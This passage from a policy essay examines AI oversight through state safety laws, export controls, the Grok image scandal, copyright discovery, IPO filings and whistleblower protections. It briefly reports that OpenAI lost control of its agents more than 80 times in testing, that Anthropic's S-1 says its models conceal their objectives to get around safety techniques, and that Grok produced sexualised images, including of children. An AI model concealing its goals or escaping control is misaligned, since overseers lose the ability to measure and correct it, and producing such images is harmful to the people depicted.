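The published frameworks have been more useful, because outsiders can compare them with what the companies do. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to assign each danger a tier from one to three. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

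OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet regulatory requirements. That answer is reasonable for hacking, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating, but poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not cover. If a court found three violations, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million under SB 53.

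California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the way it tested its models. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them. Fines under SB 53 could not do either. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

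Bonta also subpoenaed OpenAI for information that SB 53 had not produced. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But it also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and otherwise sent little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has dealt with the office constructively.

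### New York, Illinois and compulsory audits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, whereas California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports. This oversight could matter more than the shorter deadline, because the department already supervises banks and insurers and is used to examining companies that are reluctant to disclose information.

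Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. As in California, developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The Transparency Coalition is not neutral, since it campaigns for such laws and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill.

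An annual audit could settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's risk tiers. An auditor who compared a company's framework with its internal records would learn whether the company had assessed loss of control but not published the result, or had never assessed it. But a company can pass the audit by fully following an inadequate framework.

California and Virginia have prepared for audits but don't yet require them. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but lets them decide whether to use any. A newer California law, SB 813, directs a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia told a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

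The states are creating a profession of AI auditors before anyone has agreed on what those auditors should check. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks is a voluntary one from 2023 by NIST, the federal standards agency. Financial auditors have detailed rules on what counts as revenue, but no similar rule defines an adequate test for loss of control over an AI model. Auditors can still check plain facts without such a rule, such as whether a test took place.

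### The federal framework and export controls

In June 2026, a presidential order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials could look for dangerous abilities while the company still had time to add safeguards. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement, so in principle a company can decline to take part and release its model anyway.

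The government soon used other means to influence model releases. The Commerce Department's export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 19 days. US law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so export controls can stop a service sold to the public. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

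*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that has watched a rival lose its two best models will hesitate to refuse a voluntary request. However, two known interventions do not show that every leading model needs approval. Officials may have stepped in only where they saw an unusual danger.

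Outsiders cannot tell which description is right, because the government has not explained how it decides. The US medicines regulator, by contrast, publishes its reasons when it approves a drug and uses criteria that applicants can read beforehand. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the AI framework. Export law adds to the secrecy by exempting most decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and court review, and by generally keeping companies' submissions confidential. Some secrecy is easy to justify when a model can find ways to break into computer systems, but that does not explain why the government should keep its criteria and the number of its interventions secret.

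In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a partial remedy that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). METR could study this practice at Anthropic only with the company's consent.

### The Grok image scandal

Laws written for online platforms can apply to an AI company when AI laws do not. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted sexualised images of women and children in reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

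SB 53 took effect during the scandal, but it concerns catastrophes, and sexual images do not count towards its thresholds no matter how many people they harm. The European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Regulators turned to other laws. On 12 January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it. Ofcom can demand documents, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to have a service blocked. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. An outside researcher would have had no way to get those documents. On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the platform.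 It did so under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of turnover.

Within weeks, X limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, so the threat of losing whole markets may have influenced X more than the investigations did.

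Platform law applied because Grok's replies appeared on a social network, but it also had gaps. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. The British government promised to close that gap. The EU has since amended the AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. These laws deal with illegal content and the risks of a service, so they would not require xAI to tell the public how it trained the model.

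### Officials as the only readers

Much of what these laws require developers to disclose never reaches the public. The EU's technical documentation and most of the Code of Practice reports stay with the AI Office. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The text passed by the California Legislature requires Cal OES to publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, but without anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Draft rules for the EU's scientific panel, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, provided for publishing the panel's alerts without identifying the model or its developer, so a hospital could not tell whether an alert concerned the model it uses.

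Companies can be more candid about a weakness in a confidential report, because rivals and potential attackers will not read it. An official who receives reports from several companies can also notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. The public has to trust those officials, but regulators could make that trust easier to justify without exposing secrets by publishing how many reports they received, how many they followed up and what they required companies to change.

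### Companies that set their own rules

SB 53 leaves so much to the companies partly because of their lobbying. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that pressure from the technology industry weakened the bill. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise its key definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In the final version, a state department can only recommend that the legislature change them. Under the earlier drafts, the attorney general might have lowered the threshold for incident reports after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for a new law.

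The best argument for letting companies write the first version of their safety rules is that nobody else knows enough to do it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that early rules could entrench policies that do not work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules by having companies design and disclose their own safeguards and having the state check them. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case from a free-market position and adds that the law's value will depend on how the state carries it out.

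So far California has relied far more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that it is "totally up to" the companies "to choose what the rules are". That freedom also gives companies a reason to promise less. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because OpenAI had committed itself to four categories and three tiers. If OpenAI had written only that it would "consider relevant risks", it would have made no commitment that anyone could check and would not have risked a fine.

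Minimum requirements set by the state would reduce that temptation, and California may be moving towards them. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI, two years after he vetoed a stricter bill.

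## What lawsuits, securities filings and employees reveal

Some of the most specific facts about proprietary AI have come out because authors sued a company, a company wanted to sell shares, or an employee talked to a reporter. Nobody designed these channels to oversee AI models, and each channel's own purpose determines what comes out and who gets to see it.

### How discovery works

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A company can't refuse simply because the information is embarrassing or commercially valuable, and a judge can punish it for hiding or destroying evidence. Authors who sue over copyright can therefore get access to training data that the EU's public summaries barely describe.

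The judge usually issues a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and bars them from using it outside the case. The most sensitive documents often go only to the other side's outside lawyers and experts. The public learns what appears in open court, in unsealed filings and in the judge's rulings.

### The pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books. Ten months later, a ruling by Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had built its library. In 2021, before the company had released any Claude model, a co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books, and then at least five million pirated copies from Library Genesis. The company took at least two million more from another pirate library in 2022. It later spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off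 their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the originals.

Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. He ruled that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, and ordered a trial on that part of the case.

Alsup also let the authors sue on behalf of others, and the claims eventually covered about 480,000 books. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement, so Anthropic could have owed from about $360 million to $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, and the trial planned for December never took place.

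Authors could search an online list to find out whether the settlement covered their books. The list came close to the membership access that Shen and colleagues recommend, but it shows which books Anthropic downloaded, not which ones it used to train a particular model. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, subject to its duties to preserve evidence, but did not have to admit wrongdoing or publish its training data. The settlement also avoided a trial, where Anthropic's staff would have had to explain in public why they chose pirated copies and what they did with them. The authors had sued for compensation, and once they received it, their lawyers had no reason to seek further disclosure.

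### The 20 million conversations in New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce some of them almost word for word. Other publishers brought similar suits. To find out how often ChatGPT did this for real users, the publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, then proposed to run the search itself and hand over only the relevant conversations.

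In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample of ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. But a conversation that contains no copied article can still be evidence, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what else people do with ChatGPT. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

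The users had no part in the dispute. Removing a user's name does little to protect her if she has told ChatGPT about her illness, employer and town. From May to September 2025, an earlier order had also made OpenAI keep many conversations that users had deleted. The protective order reduces the risk of exposure, but it also prevents the publishers' lawyers from sharing the evidence more widely. A sample this large could help researchers study, for example, how ChatGPT discusses politics.

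Discovery also depends on the company's honesty about what it has. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are one side's accusations, but they show how hard it is to request a record or tool without knowing it exists.

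In internal messages made public in September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). His remark is relevant to the fair use defence, which is weaker if the copy competes with the original. The Trump administration has backed OpenAI in the case (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). In early November, the publishers, who claim rights to 10.8 million works, were still waiting for Stein to decide whether he could rule on the main questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

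### Why companies tell investors about risks

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement must disclose the company's finances and the material risks to its business. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy.

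If the statement contains a material falsehood, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sell the shares, who can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. The banks' lawyers therefore question the company closely before it files. The SEC's staff may ask for changes but do not vouch for the result. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged the filing's accuracy.

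### Anthropic's three filings

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice before listing in November. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

The first amendment gave investors figures that Anthropic had never included in a system card. Revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It had signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, although the commitments stretch over many years. Outsiders can't tell from this total how much compute went into Claude Fable 5.2, because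 the total covers both training and serving customers.

Anthropic also rewrote its account of how AI was speeding up its research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning two years' worth of improvement in one, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions:

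- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

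The day before the last amendment, Anthropic had published a system card saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's progress as a whole. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Once the company had decided that it had met the threshold, leaving the old sentence in the prospectus could have exposed it to lawsuits, but it faced no comparable liability for not issuing a press release.

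Anthropic gave investors its conclusion without the evidence for it, and did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner notes that the company had already redacted its forecasts from METR's public assessment. A forecast is also harder to challenge in court than a revenue figure, because investors generally have to show that the company did not believe the forecast or made it misleading by leaving out facts.

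Faster research may also attract investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 are unusually frank in places. The company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

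### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, published its S-1 in May and listed in June. In the filing, it warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexualised images made with Grok, "which has occurred in the past" (quoted in The Star, 2026, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*). It also listed Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as risks, according to Gizmodo. SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, only part of it for complaints about Grok (Zeff and Dave, 2026, *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*).

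OpenAI has also submitted an S-1, but confidentially, as Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. American rules let a company submit a draft to the SEC confidentially, provided it publishes the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. In September OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). If it stays private, the public may never see the draft.

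### What investors do not need to know

Securities law protects people who buy shares, so harm to anyone else matters mainly when it affects the company's value. Suppose bad medical advice from Claude injured patients and Anthropic paid $50 million in compensation. Because that is only about 0.3% of its revenue for one quarter, its lawyers might reasonably decide that investors did not need to be told. SpaceX's prospectus presents the people whose photographs Grok altered as a source of lawsuits and lost markets.

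Companies also have a reason to list every danger they can think of, because a clear warning helps them defend themselves if the danger comes about. A reader of Anthropic's 94 pages of risks can't easily tell which ones worry its engineers most.

Shareholders have limited power to act on what they learn. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust that the company created will generally choose a majority of the board. Investors who dislike Anthropic's approach to safety can still sell their shares, or sue if the company misled them.

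### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can describe decisions that never appear in court records or a prospectus, but for years OpenAI made this very expensive. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which were often worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

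Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI such powers. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. In July, unnamed whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts had also discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities, which an SEC rule forbids.

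In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protected them too little because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

### Protections since 2024

California's SB 53 partly addresses that argument. Since January 2026, large developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. An engineer on another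 team, or a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper, has to rely on other laws.

In the EU, general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect someone who goes public, but usually only after officials have failed to act or when the danger is imminent. The AI Office also accepts anonymous reports through an encrypted website. On a page last updated in December 2026, Anthropic publishes a policy that prohibits retaliation against staff who report breaches of its own safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Such a policy covers promises that no law requires, but the company can change it.

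### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the relevant passages, and a senator opened an investigation the next day. Outside testers could have found such conversations, but without the document they could not have established that staff had approved them.

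In December 2025, Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research team was in danger of becoming an advocacy arm. People close to the team said the company had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. Readers would need to see the unpublished work to settle the dispute.

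In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had debated months earlier whether to warn Canadian police about a user who described gun violence to ChatGPT. The company had closed the account but did not contact the police until after the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said the conversations had not met its standard for a credible and imminent threat. The disclosure led Canadian ministers to summon the company to explain its internal rule on when to call the police.

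### Speed, reliability and audience

| Channel | Speed | Reliability | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Usually months or years | High for documents and sworn testimony, though each side selects what helps it | Lawyers, experts and the judge; the public sees part |
| Securities filings | Before a share sale, then at least quarterly | High for financial figures, lower for forecasts | Everyone |
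| Employees | Sometimes days | Strong with authentic documents, variable without | Officials, or a journalist and her readers |

A leak can prompt a faster response than a lawsuit, but it depends on someone being willing to risk their career. Share ownership may make employees more hesitant, because an Anthropic employee who reveals a serious fault could now reduce the value of her own shares within minutes. Anthropic and SpaceX must report their results every quarter and certain major events within four business days. Investors who sue over these reports generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, which makes such suits harder than those over an S-1.

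California's case against OpenAI may produce more evidence about safety than the copyright suits did, because the attorney general is asking how the company tested its models. Discovery could give him the incident records he accuses OpenAI of withholding. But OpenAI could settle before trial, and the public would then see those records only if the settlement required their publication.
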